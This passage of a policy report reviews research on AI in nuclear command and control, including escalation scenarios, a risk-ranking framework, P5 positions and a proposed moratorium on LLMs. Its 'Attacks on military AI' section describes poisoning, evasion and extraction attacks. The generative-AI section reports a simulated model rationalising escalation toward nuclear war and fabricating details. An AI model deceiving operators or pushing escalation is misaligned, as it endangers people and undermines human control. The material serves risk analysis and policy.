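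Even without the legal duty, a government could treat every update to early-warning software as a new system, test it independently and write those conditions into its contracts. The warning about rubber-stamping also applies, since a leader with one recommendation and a few minutes to respond may approve it without real judgement. Bias would more likely come from the designers' assumptions about an enemy, as Saalman warned.

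The limits on area, duration and type of target are less useful. They suit a weapon that searches for targets, but military planners choose nuclear targets in advance, and the main uncertainty is whether a reported attack is real. An autonomous nuclear vehicle such as Poseidon is a partial exception, since its makers could limit where it goes and for how long.

Conventional forces can also learn from their mistakes, because they carry out many strikes and can investigate those that go wrong. Nuclear forces have no such record, so engineers would have to simulate the attacks to test a warning system 30,000 times. The prospect of a trial or an inquiry may make an officer more careful with a loitering weapon, but it has less force in nuclear decisions because the courts might not survive a nuclear exchange.

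## The European Leadership Network on several technologies acting at once

In its nuclear project, SIPRI studied what AI could do in each part of a nuclear force, while the European Leadership Network (ELN) started from the leader who has to make decisions in a crisis. AI, cyber operations, satellites, fast missiles and disinformation could all affect that leader within the same few minutes. The ELN calls them "emerging and disruptive technologies" and argues that governments should assess them together, because several acting at once may have effects that none has alone.

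The ELN and its partners launched the project in 2020. Researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, first reviewed 75 English-language sources. In January 2021 the ELN and Oracle Partnership, a forecasting firm, held an online workshop for 20 former senior officials, including former NATO secretaries general. The European Leadership Network (2021) based the exercise on a "worst case scenario". The European Leadership Network's *Nuclear and New Technologies* reports that participants expected more uncertainty and less time to decide, but also some new opportunities. They also worried that decision-makers did not understand the technologies. Because the organisers chose a bad case, the workshop is better evidence of what experienced officials fear than of what is likely.

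### Five decisions on the way to nuclear war

The project's most detailed analysis is *Nuclear decision-making, complexity and emerging and disruptive technologies*, by the Livermore researchers Durkalec, Péczeli and Radzinsky (2022). They objected that most earlier studies covered one technology at a time and did not examine how its effects change as a war gets worse. They imagined a regional conventional war between nuclear-armed rivals in 2025–2030 and reasoned through five decisions a leader might face.

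For each decision, the European Leadership Network study covers the leader's circumstances, including whether the leader can tell what is happening, discuss it and control the forces. It also covers the available choices: what a nuclear step would achieve, whether it would work and how the enemy might respond.

They also listed five features of nuclear decisions that they expected to last:

- A national leader has to authorise any use of nuclear weapons.
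- Leaders consult others if they have time, and probably briefly even if they have very little.
- Information reaches them from many sources, largely through computers.
- Armed forces rely on plans they have made in advance.
- Leaders want a second-strike capability.

The paper covers AI, AI-assisted cyber operations, space systems, autonomous systems, hypersonic weapons and quantum technology. It assesses them mostly in combination, because armed forces are likely to use them that way. These are some of the effects it describes:

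| Decision | Pressure towards nuclear escalation | Help with restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Send a nuclear signal, such as a higher alert | Cyberattacks and blinded satellites during a nuclear exercise look like preparation for an attack | AI analysis of data from drones and satellites clarifies what the enemy is doing |
| Use a nuclear weapon first | Fast missiles and anti-satellite weapons make a leader fear losing the option later | Conventional and cyber strikes achieve the military aim instead |
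| Respond to a limited nuclear attack | The enemy disguises the size and target of its strike | Better damage assessment shows that the attack was limited |
| Widen the nuclear attacks | A state with damaged sensors mistakes a limited strike for an attempt to kill its leaders | Surviving sensors and communications help prevent mistakes |
| Start an all-out nuclear war | Quantum sensors and AI seem able to find the enemy's remaining submarines and launchers | Better-protected forces make a disarming strike hopeless |

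The same technologies can have opposite effects at different stages of a conflict. Before any nuclear use, hypersonic missiles with low-yield warheads, cyberattacks on air defences and AI that finds targets could tempt a leader to strike early. After an enemy's first strike, they could allow a smaller and more precise reply. Some tools run out, such as a secret software flaw that may work only once. A leader's trust in advisory software will depend on how it performed earlier in the war.

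Durkalec and colleagues reached these findings by reasoning, without data from real crises or experiments. They acknowledge that this kind of exercise cannot foresee every interaction, and that politics, emotion and military aims may matter more than technology. Their method can find dangers that a study of one technology would miss, but it cannot show which column of the table will prevail.

### Attacks on military AI

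Durkalec and colleagues warned that an enemy could exploit a leader's confidence in software. In a short ELN commentary, *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI-enabled military systems*, Saltini (2024) explained how attackers might do so.

Attackers could poison a program's training data, for instance to make it identify friendly forces as hostile. In evasion, they change what the program sees rather than the program itself, perhaps by doctoring drone images to hide a mobile missile launcher. They can also extract secrets, including how the program works or what classified data its makers used. They can also shut a system down, which is a threat to any computer.

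Saltini argues that such attacks often take less skill than building the system, and that fixing one weakness can make another worse. The first point is most convincing for software that anyone can buy or query. Poisoning a closed military program usually requires access to its training data, and evasion is much harder without a copy to practise on. Theft is therefore especially serious, because attackers could test their attacks privately on a stolen model.

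The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, argues that military AI does not create fundamentally new kinds of vulnerability, but that attacks will have greater consequences once armed forces depend on it. Saltini also focuses on consequences, arguing that nuclear-armed states are reluctant to put AI into the critical parts of NC3, but that AI in conventional surveillance may supply information to those parts. If deceived, that AI could report a threat that doesn't exist. An attack that crippled networked conventional forces might also, in an extreme case, lead a state to consider limited nuclear use.

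She recommends that states measure these cyber risks, keep people in charge, maintain the ability to return to manual control and leave AI out of critical NC3 functions. Manual control is a safeguard only if crews still practise it.

### A checklist for governments

In July 2024 the ELN published a tool that governments could use to assess their own risks. *Technological Complexity and Risk Reduction* (Bianco and Paul, 2024) covers AI, autonomous systems and drones, anti-satellite weapons, deepfakes, cyber operations and quantum technologies. It leaves out hypersonic missiles because ballistic missiles already fly at such speeds and experts dispute how much the new types add. This reasoning is fair as far as the weapons are concerned, but short flight times cause much of the time pressure that makes the other technologies dangerous.

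The European Leadership Network's *A Guardrails and Self-Assessment (GSA) Framework for Emerging and Disruptive Technologies* (2024) sorts risks into those that come from the technology, from the people using it and from relations between states. For each risk it offers "guardrails", which are recommended actions or promises, and open questions for officials to answer. One question is whether a state has measurable signs that its operators rely too much on software. The framework also recommends backup systems, tests for cyber weaknesses, digital signatures on data and better ways to detect deepfakes.

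A state can begin immediately, without negotiating. Bianco and Paul intended the guardrails for discussion with Britain, France and the United States, and the questions for states less willing to make commitments. But the questions have no pass mark, and governments need not show anyone their answers. Under one guardrail, states would promise to keep such systems out of NC3 unless they are "reliable, transparent, and trustworthy", a test that any government could claim to meet.

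The framework also assesses most risks one at a time, although it is meant to assess their combined effect. Six technologies can form 57 combinations of two or more, so covering them all would be difficult. Working through scenarios is a more practical way to look for dangerous combinations.

Alexandra Bell, a US State Department official, spoke at the ELN's launch event in Geneva that month. She thanked the ELN and said the subject required "new and innovative thinking" (Bell, 2024, *Remarks at NPT PrepCom Side Event on Technological Complexity and Nuclear Reduction*). Her attendance is evidence that officials were interested, but not that Washington used the checklist.

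### Three errors in one night

Suppose two nuclear-armed neighbours, A and B, are fighting a conventional war. Hackers break into a ground station that receives data from A's early-warning satellite, and A can no longer see B's missile bases.

The first error would be to treat missing data as evidence of an attack. Officers might think B has disabled the satellite before launching its missiles. They could check with radar and a second ground station on a separate network. If that station still receives the satellite's signal, the satellite is working and the fault is on the ground. The backups and monitoring the ELN recommends would help here.

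Such an intrusion has a partial precedent in the cyberattack on KA-SAT, a commercial satellite network, which cut users' connections around the start of the invasion of Ukraine. The European Union condemned Russia for the attack in May 2022 (Carnegie Endowment, 2022). It shows that hackers can disrupt a satellite service without touching the satellite, though falsifying a military warning feed would be harder.

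At 2.16 a video spreads online in which B's president appears to say he has ordered a nuclear launch. The video adds false evidence of B's intentions and seems to explain the missing data. A's officials could look for the statement on B's official channels, call B on a hotline and check whether B's launchers have moved.

At 2.20 an AI program sends A's leader a summary that presents the loss of satellite data and the president's announcement as signs of an imminent attack. It treats the two events as confirming each other, although the same attacker may be behind both. It also counts news reports about the video as extra sources and omits the warning that nobody has authenticated it. A language model could also invent details. A careful design would show the source of each claim and prevent unverified material from raising the program's confidence. An officer should also read the original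 reports, as American officers did with raw sensor data in 1979.

Each error is manageable alone, but together they are more dangerous because the first weakens the checks on the others. A has lost the satellite images that could have shown that B's launchers had not moved. The hotline may use the same ground station, and the same few officers have to investigate everything.

Suppose each check would normally miss its error one time in ten. If the checks worked independently, all three errors would get through once in 1,000 cases:

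0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

If the intrusion leaves the other two checks missing half of all errors, the chance is

0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025

That is one case in 40, or 25 times as many. The numbers are invented, but testing each system separately would not reveal the increase.

Even then, no sensor has detected a missile. A well-designed procedure would require at least a detection, ideally by two different kinds of sensor, before anyone considered launching. A's leader is more likely to raise the alert level and disperse the launchers than to launch, and B may read those steps as preparation for an attack.

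The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), an American research organisation, divides an American decision to use nuclear weapons into assessing the situation, developing options and directing the forces. All three errors in this example occur during assessment. Time spent resolving them leaves less time for developing options, the stage when advisers could suggest something other than a nuclear response.

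### Deepfakes in the May 2025 conflict

One of the deepfakes that circulated during the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 appeared to show Pakistan's military spokesman, Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, admitting the loss of two aircraft. Several Indian news outlets reported the claim before fact-checkers found that the video was an altered recording of an earlier press conference.

This makes the second step of the scenario more plausible. Someone produced a convincing forgery of an official during a short war between nuclear-armed states, and professional journalists repeated it. A program that counted their reports as separate confirmations would have made the mistake described in the example.

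However, there is no public evidence that the video misled a commander or affected a nuclear decision. Pakistan knew what it had lost, and a false report of two lost aircraft is much less alarming than a false launch order. Much of the other misinformation was old footage or video-game clips, which did not need AI. The two armies also used their hotline on 10 May to arrange a ceasefire. But governments have reasons to hide it when they are fooled, so some officials may still have believed a fake.

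### Testing the idea in a simulated crisis

The ELN has tried to study these interactions with a "digital twin", a virtual copy of a real system that engineers update with live data. It tested a prototype with the AI and Cyber Futures Institute between October 2024 and February 2025. In *Technological complexity and risk reduction*, Pogrebna, Paul and colleagues (2025) suggest that governments could use such models to replay past crises and change one condition at a time. They acknowledge that researchers disagree about which events count as nuclear crises, and that states could misuse the technology to plan for war. A true twin would need live data from a nuclear command system, which outside researchers cannot get, so the prototype is closer to a computer-assisted crisis game.

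*Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) describes a workshop with military advisers, behavioural scientists, technology developers and others. Each group played the same crisis three times. The first round had no disruptive technologies, and the second added deepfakes, other AI-generated misinformation and cyber disruption. The third kept these and added AI warnings about points where bias might affect the group's judgement. The warnings were based on the ELN's checklist and did not recommend a decision.

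Participants tended to trust AI when it supported what they already thought and to dismiss it when it did not. This trust is selective, unlike automation bias. In the scenario above, a leader who already expected an attack would probably believe the false summary. A leader who did not might reject it, but could also reject a correct warning. Pogrebna and Paul also found that confident speakers often influenced a group's decision more than the data did.

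The design makes it hard to measure whether the warnings helped. Every group played in the same order, so by the third round they knew the crisis and had already seen the deepfakes. Any improvement could have come from practice. A stronger test would give some groups the warnings and others none, and compare them in a crisis that was new to both.

### More warnings and more time

New technologies could also make this kind of crisis safer. Commercial satellite images and drones might show A that B's launchers were still in their shelters. A second satellite network could keep the hotline open, and a better AI program might detect that all the news reports came from one unsigned video. Durkalec and colleagues describe such benefits at every stage of a war. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* similarly argues that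 better detection could strengthen deterrence if states manage hazards such as automation bias and software flaws.

This is a serious objection to the claim that more technology must mean more danger, a claim the ELN does not make in its own research. Whether extra sources help depends on how independent they are, because a second warning is worth little if it repeats the first one's errors. Drones, satellites and radars may fail for different reasons, but if one program combines their data, an attacker who deceives that program can defeat them all. Separate programs avoid this weakness, though they may give a leader contradictory advice that takes time to resolve.

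The benefits will also be uneven. A rich state can buy several warning systems and keep them on separate networks. A state with one early-warning satellite and one ground station has far fewer sources to check a warning against, and its rival's faster missiles would still shorten the time it has to decide.

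## The European Leadership Network's 2023 study of five nuclear powers

In *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, Saltini (2023) compared how the P5 wanted to use AI in nuclear command and what they feared, and examined whether they could agree on limits. The ELN released her report on 13 November 2023 with four papers on individual countries, a year before it published its checklist for governments.

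### How Saltini made the study

The country papers are annotated bibliographies that collect official documents, journal articles and the work of outside experts, and summarise the debate in each country. *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023), by Su and Yuan, who both then worked at SIPRI, covers Chinese-language sources, including articles by military officers. Fayet, of the French research institute Ifri, wrote *French thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023). Oleg Shakirov wrote *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023), and Saltini herself wrote *UK thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023).

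The study included no dedicated paper on the United States. Much of the existing literature was already about American forces, so Saltini relied on her own reading of publicly available documents.

The ELN then held two workshops. At the first, the researchers who wrote the country papers presented their findings. The second brought together analysts, scholars, defence practitioners and people from private companies, with experts from all five states. They played two tabletop exercises about how a crisis might escalate or ease if one side believed its adversary had put AI into its NC3.

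Saltini describes the discussions as confidential. She does not say how many people took part, and she reports no interviews. The project established what people in or near each country had written about AI in NC3, and what the specialists said about it. Saltini claims too much when she writes that the project established how the five states use, and want to use, AI in NC3.

In the exercises, many participants chose traditional systems over AI as information accumulated, both for early warning and for analysing data. Younger participants seemed readier to trust AI. Participants also wanted a second warning system that did not depend on the same AI data sources. The study gives no numbers and had no comparison group that played without AI, so it is unclear how strong these tendencies were.

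### Written rules and learned patterns

Saltini points out that nuclear forces have used some kinds of AI since the cold war, mostly rule-based software, which engineers can inspect. A typical rule would alert an officer when a radar and a satellite report the same missile. Such software is dependable, but less so when events differ from what the programmers expected.

Deep learning, the main approach in AI today, passes data through many layers of simple calculations. During training, the computer adjusts the numbers in these layers until the results fit the examples. The finished program may contain billions of these numbers, so nobody can tell what rule it follows just by looking at them. Saltini is most concerned about the transformer, the design behind most LLMs, because one model can take on many tasks. She considers these models too unreliable and too hard to explain for critical nuclear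 functions.

Participants in her workshops complained that policy specialists were often confused about which kind of AI they were discussing. An official may be right that AI has been part of nuclear command for decades, but the record of those older systems is not evidence about LLMs.

Older software can be unsafe even when engineers can read it. The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 came from systems without machine learning. Saltini also thought that states modernising their NC3 might already be adding machine-learning software of unknown types, so the distinction between old and new software may be less clear in real systems than in theory.

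### Ranking uses by risk

Saltini proposes judging a system by its technology and by its place in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The technological measures are transparency, the range of tasks a model can do, its performance, how far it improves with more data and computing power, and its reliability. Reliability covers whether the model makes confident errors, is vulnerable to cyberattack, and behaves as people want it to.

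She then ranks the places where a state might use the system:

| Impact if it fails | Saltini's examples |
|---|---|
| Low | Monitoring equipment, choosing communication paths, training |
| Moderate | Analysing sensor data, cyber defence, logistics |
| High | Suggesting actions in a crisis, spotting launch preparations, identifying targets |
| Very high | Retaliating without human involvement |

The last measure is autonomy. Light automation covers a single task, a semi-autonomous system leaves crucial decisions to people, and a fully autonomous one acts alone.

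Rating AI by use is more useful than a general rule for or against it, because the same model may be harmless in a training room and dangerous in a command post. But the categories overlap. A program that searches satellite photographs for missiles being fuelled is both analysing sensor data, which is rated moderate risk, and spotting launch preparations, which is rated high risk, so a government could choose whichever label suited it.

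Saltini says that others could develop the framework into a scoring system, but does not give one. The choice of formula would matter, as an invented example shows. Suppose impact runs from 1 to 4 and autonomy from 1 to 3. System A identifies targets with light automation and scores 3 for impact and 1 for autonomy. System B analyses sensor data semi-autonomously and scores 2 for each. Adding the scores gives both systems 4, while multiplying them gives A 3 and B 4.

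| Way of combining the scores | A | B | Riskier system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add them | 4 | 4 | Equal |
| Multiply them | 3 | 4 | B |
| Take the higher one | 3 | 2 | A |

Five governments would have to settle this before they could agree on which systems to prohibit.

Systems in the low-impact category may also pose risks. The chip that caused the false alarm of June 1980 was in equipment that sent messages to command posts, not in a sensor or a decision aid. Shakirov recommended that states study how AI in auxiliary systems might affect critical ones, and Saltini found that the five nuclear powers had hardly discussed this question.

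### What the five states accept and rule out

The study's main finding is that all five powers see value in AI for early warning, surveillance, decision support and secure communications, but that none accepts full automation of nuclear decisions.

| State | Uses that officials or experts favour | Limit on AI | Basis for the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Early warning, intelligence analysis, decision support, missile guidance | People make the final decision | Consensus among scholars and some officers; official papers on human control do not mention nuclear weapons |
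| France | Combining intelligence, planning, protecting communications | People always have a role in nuclear decisions | Official commitment to the principle, but no official document on AI in NC3 |
| Russia | Processing radar data, guarding sites, maintenance, decision support | People remain central to nuclear use | Mostly military and academic journals |
| United Kingdom | Data analysis, planning, awareness of the situation | People keep political control of nuclear weapons | Official commitment, but little on how AI relates to nuclear strategy |
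| United States | Early warning, intelligence, planning, sending orders, targeting | A human in the loop for critical nuclear decisions | Official policy |

Saltini's own, longer table of uses separates official sources from experts, which shows where its evidence is weak. It has no official sources for Russia. The American and Chinese entries for early warning record an official wish for better warning but don't mention AI. Several British and French entries come from strategies that cover AI in defence generally, not in nuclear forces specifically. The table therefore shows where AI might be useful to each state, but only sometimes shows that officials have proposed it for nuclear forces.

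### China

Su and Yuan found a large Chinese literature on possible nuclear uses of AI. One group of analysts described three uses: better intelligence analysis and advice, improved command and control, and launchers with more autonomy. They thought such launchers were technically achievable, but saw obstacles in reliability, law, public opinion, and whether the armed forces would trust them.

A 2021 Chinese position paper said that people must control weapon systems and be able to suspend them at any time, but it did not say whether this applied to nuclear command. Su and Yuan inferred China's limit on AI in nuclear command from the writings of policy experts, academics and some military officers, who agreed that at the strategic level AI should only assist with command.

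Chinese writers disagreed about how AI would affect nuclear stability. Some argued that AI could be dangerous by weakening confidence in a rival's ability to retaliate, even if it did not destroy that ability. Others thought AI would mainly affect conventional war, and doubted that it could fundamentally change the ability of American, Russian or Chinese nuclear weapons to survive an attack or get through defences. Saalman had stressed the Chinese fear of missing an attack, but Su and Yuan also quote writers who feared that intelligent warning systems would make false alarms harder to stop.

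Chinese authors also complained of too little training data, no combat experience against which to check their models, and dependence on American technology. One proposed collecting data from online war games. These games could supply many examples, but their players know that nobody will die.

Saltini reasons that China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first should steer it towards AI for early warning, rapid response and accurate retaliation. She notes that a launch-on-warning posture could change those priorities. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, has since argued that China's progress towards such a posture gives it more reason to use AI on early-warning data. The argument about incentives makes sense, but it isn't evidence that China has installed such software.

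Chinese specialists have also continued to discuss the dangers. In April 2025 Zhang Gaosheng, of the China Institute of International Studies, described several ways AI in NC3 could increase the risk of nuclear escalation. In *China and AI-Military Integration*, Yuan (2026) returned to the subject he had covered with Su, and explained that the Chinese armed forces have made 2035 an important date for modernisation, with AI among its main pillars. That target applies to the armed forces as a whole, and China has published no comparable plan for its nuclear command.

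### Russia

Shakirov found that military journals covered maintenance, early warning and command, while international relations journals covered strategic stability and arms control. Few people wrote for both, so those who understood the technology were mostly not the ones writing about how other governments might react to it.

Russian experts said AI was already used to guard stationary and mobile objects and patrol routes. They thought it could help radars recognise targets and help staff plan retaliation. Saltini's table also lists the possible semi-automatic transmission of launch orders, again from unofficial sources. Extracts from *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* describe a model in the Russian literature, meant for the Strategic Missile Forces, that weighs signs of equipment faults.

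There was general agreement that people should remain central to any nuclear use, but not on how much control they should have. At a Vienna event in March 2024, Shakirov said Russia had no formal document on how it should or would use military AI, although its defence ministry reportedly adopted a concept for it in 2022. According to Fox News, the analyst Samuel Bendett thinks the fact that Russia still has Perimeter implies that it prefers semi-automatic systems to fully automatic ones. This is possible, but states also keep old systems because replacing them is expensive and risky.

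Saltini connected Russia's interest in resilient communications to its doctrine, under which an attack on its nuclear command could justify nuclear use. In November 2024, after her report, Vladimir Putin approved a revised doctrine whose conditions for nuclear use include reliable information about a mass launch of aircraft, missiles or drones that cross the Russian border. Software that distinguishes a wave of drones from a wave of cruise missiles could now have more influence on a nuclear decision, even if nobody describes it as nuclear software.

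More recent evidence is mainly about the war in Ukraine. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, concluded that Russia applies AI selectively, where it helps on the battlefield. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* covers Russia's long effort to build an automated command system for forces and weapons. Russia may later apply that experience to its nuclear forces, but so far this is a guess.

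### The United States

American officials have been the most explicit about what they want. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review called for better warning and attack assessment, advanced decision-support technology and stronger communications. Outside experts then explained how AI might provide these. Saltini identified American interest in giving leaders more time, sending orders faster and finding counterforce targets, the use that rivals have most reason to fear.

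The United States wants its nuclear weapons to deter some non-nuclear attacks as well as nuclear ones, protect allies, and provide options for many kinds of war. This broad doctrine may explain its interest in AI for planning and targeting. But Saltini's official evidence for AI in targeting comes from General Michael Kurilla, who testified in 2022 before taking command of American forces in the Middle East. He had no nuclear command, so his remarks are poor evidence about nuclear targeting.

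The commitment to keep a human in the loop is much better documented. It covers critical decisions about nuclear weapons but leaves open how much software may shape the information a president receives. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* identifies this as a gap in promises about launch decisions, because AI elsewhere in the system could give leaders false confidence in what they know.

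The question remained open in 2025. That February, the Federation of American Scientists convened nuclear experts, AI specialists, officials and academics to discuss risks, benefits and policy, according to its *AI x Nuclear Command, Control, and Communication* (2025). In *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2025), Mennesson and Harjani also expected efficiency gains but warned that AI could compromise nuclear decisions.

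SIPRI (2026) compared AI in the nuclear postures, norms and systems of the United States, China and India. It had to rely on technical, media and industry reports because official statements were not clear enough. Greater American openness about military AI has therefore not removed the uncertainty about AI's nuclear use.

### Britain and France

Britain accepts AI for analysing data and supporting decisions, and wants to keep up with adversaries. Its 2022 Defence AI Strategy stresses lawful, ethical and responsible use. According to the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation's *Artificial Intelligence and NC3* (2024), Saltini said at the center's March 2024 event that Britain had no interest in fully autonomous decision-making.

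Britain keeps at least one ballistic missile submarine on patrol at all times, so Saltini thought it would value AI that protected its links to the submarines. This is a reasonable guess, but Britain has said almost nothing about AI in its nuclear strategy.

None of the official French documents Fayet read dealt directly with AI in NC3. She attributed this to a small community of specialists, a belief that the technology was immature, and a conservative debate in which talk of AI seems to spoil the "purity" of deterrence. In her summary, people in France think either that nuclear AI is too dangerous to discuss or that it will never happen and so doesn't need discussing.

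The French armed forces want AI for planning, intelligence, logistics, cyber defence and training. Fayet suspected that France might also use AI-enabled tools in the computer simulations that have certified its warheads since it gave up nuclear tests. France keeps only the nuclear forces it thinks it needs to deter threats to its core interests. Saltini expected it to favour resilient systems that could, in an extreme case, work without AI.

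French experts worry more about other countries' AI, especially if it encourages launch on warning or makes nuclear forces easier to detect. Fayet reported growing French interest by March 2024. In July 2025 Britain and France declared that they could coordinate their nuclear forces while keeping them independent. Each therefore has a practical reason to learn what software the other relies on, but neither has published an account of it.

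### Does doctrine explain the differences?

Saltini thought nuclear doctrine deeply influenced how each state would use AI, but her reasoning is hard to test. A state that promises never to strike first needs early warning so that it can retaliate, and a state that might strike first needs it so that it can act in time. Both therefore want early warning, and her table shows interest in it in all five states.

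Doctrine may do more to explain the other uses, such as American interest in counterforce or British concern with submarine communications, but geography, money and the age of existing equipment could explain them just as well. The study cannot separate these causes because it covers only five states and has little information on real systems.

The countries also differ in how the state works with civilian industry. China tries to merge civilian and military technology under a policy of "military-civil fusion", while the United States works with private companies that remain more separate from the state. Russia relies on state programmes, and sanctions and emigration weaken its commercial sector. A limit on AI suppliers would therefore work differently in each country.

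### The proposed moratorium

Saltini's best-known recommendation is that the P5 should stop integrating high-risk AI models, mainly LLMs and similar general-purpose models, into the most sensitive parts of NC3. She had already called for a moratorium in an ELN commentary in July 2023, four months before the report.

It is unclear when Saltini's proposed moratorium would end. In the full report, it lasts until the models are "entirely interpretable" and their technological risks are solved. On the ELN's page for the report, it lasts only until states have agreed on a comprehensive risk framework. States might agree on a framework within a few years, but nobody knows whether engineers can ever make a large neural network entirely interpretable, so the version in the full report could amount to a permanent ban.

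A moratorium would be as hard to verify as any other limit on nuclear software, and states might hesitate to give up a tool that could detect attacks more accurately. Supporters can answer that a moratorium is partly in each state's own interest, because a country that puts an unreliable model into its warning system endangers itself whether or not its rivals do the same. This argument is persuasive for software that recommends a launch, since none of the five states claims to want it. It is less persuasive for sensor analysis, where a state that fears a surprise attack may accept some errors in return for speed.

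At the Vienna event, some participants objected that a map of risks would soon be out of date. Saltini replied that her measures could apply to future models as well as present ones. Governments would still need to test each new model and change its rating, so regular meetings matter more than the original list.

### Talks among rivals

Saltini recommended that the five states describe how they manage AI risks in their reports to NPT meetings, and bring companies and academics into those meetings. She also wanted them to agree on methods of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses, and to set up a shared laboratory for it. The states might use civilian models or invented warning data for these tests, but they are very unlikely to submit real nuclear software, because an attacker could use a weakness the laboratory found.

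For less risky systems, she proposed official "track-1" talks between the United States and China and between the United States and Russia on human control and excessive reliance on automation. Experts would hold unofficial "track-2" meetings on technical matters, such as how to test whether a supervisor can oversee a machine. Experts can speak more freely than diplomats but cannot commit a government.

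The country papers add more modest steps. Shakirov suggested adding AI terms to the P5's shared glossary of nuclear terms. He also proposed "fear-mapping", in which states list the outcomes they dread and work out how to prevent them. He asked whether states could agree not to interfere with AI in each other's nuclear systems. Su told the Vienna audience that there was no benchmark for how much AI in NC3 was acceptable, or for what a rival might regard as escalation. In Saltini's paper, Britain's contribution would include a joint P5 pledge to keep people involved in critical nuclear decisions.

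A glossary is a small measure, but it would help clarify what the five states mean by a human in the loop. All five accept the idea, but Saltini could not tell how far their interpretations matched. One government might mean that a president approves a launch, and another that officers also check every warning the president receives.

### Who speaks for a state

Because official plans are secret, the country papers rely on outsiders, whose views may differ from those plans. Two Chinese military analysts quoted by Su and Yuan took their list of nuclear uses of AI from a 2019 English-language article by the scholar James Johnson. The list shows what Chinese officers were reading but may reveal little about what China was building. Public writing by officers is still useful because it shows which ideas they can discuss openly and which risks they recognise.

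The United States publishes the most of the five, but it was the only one without a country paper that compared official policy with the views of its own experts. The US State Department funded the project. There is no sign that it dictated the findings, but its funding may make them less persuasive to the other four governments.

The same few specialists appear in both institutes' work. Su later co-wrote SIPRI's 2025 report on governing AI in nuclear forces, and SIPRI thanked Yuan for reviewing it. Similar conclusions from SIPRI and the ELN are therefore not entirely independent.

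### Four missing arsenals

The study does not cover India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea, which have only about 500 warheads between them. This choice suited the recommendations, because the P5 have an established forum for talks and regular NPT meetings that the other four do not share.

However, warhead numbers are a poor guide to where a machine's mistake would matter most, as the short flight times between India and Pakistan show. All nine nuclear-armed states have shown interest in advanced military AI, according to a SIPRI paper republished by TRANSCEND as *Nuclear Weapons and Artificial Intelligence*. SIPRI's 2020 adoption tables included India, Pakistan and North Korea, and its 2026 comparison covered India again.

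A P5 moratorium would leave the other four nuclear-armed states free to install the models it prohibits. It could also be hard to sustain among the five, because China plans against India as well as the United States and might not accept limits on its warning systems that India did not share.

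## European Leadership Network arguments about generative AI in nuclear decisions

The moratorium that Saltini proposed in 2023 applied mainly to LLMs, the best-known kind of generative AI. Generative AI is software that produces text, images or other material. Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, explained her technical objections more fully. She wrote this policy brief, with EU funding, for a seminar of the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, a network of think tanks. The ELN published it in February 2025, after she had left its staff. The brief presents her own views, as the ELN takes no formal policy positions.

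### Why an LLM may be a bad adviser

An LLM writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, based on patterns in its training text, without checking the result against the world. It can therefore produce a false statement as fluently as a true one, an error known as hallucination. If an officer asks which base a missile came from and none of the reports names one, the model may name a real base anyway, because such reports usually name one. Saltini points out that hallucination results from how the models work and is not a malfunction. She also applies the term to image software that detects objects that aren't there, although older target-recognition programs made false detections too.

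Saltini also objects that the models are opaque, a point she had raised in 2023. A leader who receives a warning minutes before a possible impact needs to know what it is based on. Asking the model to explain its output doesn't solve this, because it generates the explanation in the same way as its other text.

Saltini argues that engineers face a trade-off because simpler models are easier to understand but perform worse. She extends this argument to mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers study the components of a trained model to find out what they do. This seems mistaken, because studying a model doesn't make it perform worse. The method's real limit is that it has so far explained only small parts of what large models do.

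Neither LLMs nor people can fully explain their judgements, but armed forces have long experience of the mistakes that tired or frightened officers make and very little of the mistakes that LLMs make.

Saltini also repeats her 2024 warning that attackers can deceive or corrupt AI in ways that do not work on ordinary software. Her fourth objection is misalignment, where a model's behaviour does not match what people want. She cites a simulation in which a model justified moving towards nuclear war by writing "I just want to have peace in the world". She adds in a note that the models came straight from their developers and that further training could probably change this behaviour. The example is therefore weak evidence of how a model would behave after an armed force had prepared it for nuclear decisions.

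A fifth objection, and perhaps the strongest, is that there is no real data on nuclear war. SIPRI made this point about early-warning software in 2020, but Saltini only touches on it in two notes about how models handle events unlike their training data. An LLM's training data includes a great deal about nuclear crises, but much of that is theory, fiction and argument, and no government has ever had to respond to a nuclear attack by another nuclear power.

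### What Saltini would allow

Saltini accepts that AI could sort intelligence, combine data from many sensors into one picture, and search satellite images for signs that an adversary is preparing a launch. She thinks it is most useful for narrow tasks in which a second system or a person can catch its errors. She also sees a use for hallucinations in training and war games, where unrealistic events can help officers prepare for surprises.

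Her test is that a failure of the AI should never have catastrophic consequences. A program that suggests which photographs an analyst should look at first could pass if analysts also checked a sample of the others. It would not pass if a missile warning depended on it alone.

Military officials put more emphasis on speed. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which oversees American nuclear forces, said in October 2024 that AI could improve decisions by collecting and processing data automatically and sharing it faster with allies. He also wanted to keep a human in the loop, and called for research into the "cascading effects" of AI models and how they could enter nuclear decisions indirectly.

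Cotton's case is reasonable. Sensors produce more data than staff can read, so they could miss an early sign of an attack. Faster processing could also give a president more time to think, if commanders don't use the time saved to speed up the rest of the procedure.

Saltini recommended that the EU set up a task force on AI and nuclear weapons before the next REAIM summit, part of a series of conferences on responsible military AI that began in 2023. She also recommended that it draft a working paper for the 2026 NPT review conference and fund research on how an AI failure might lead to nuclear use. The nuclear-weapon states could then agree on thresholds for the riskiest uses of AI. The EU can convene meetings and fund research, but France is its only nuclear-armed member, so most of the states that would have to accept the thresholds are outside it.

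### Five models in a simulated crisis, 2024

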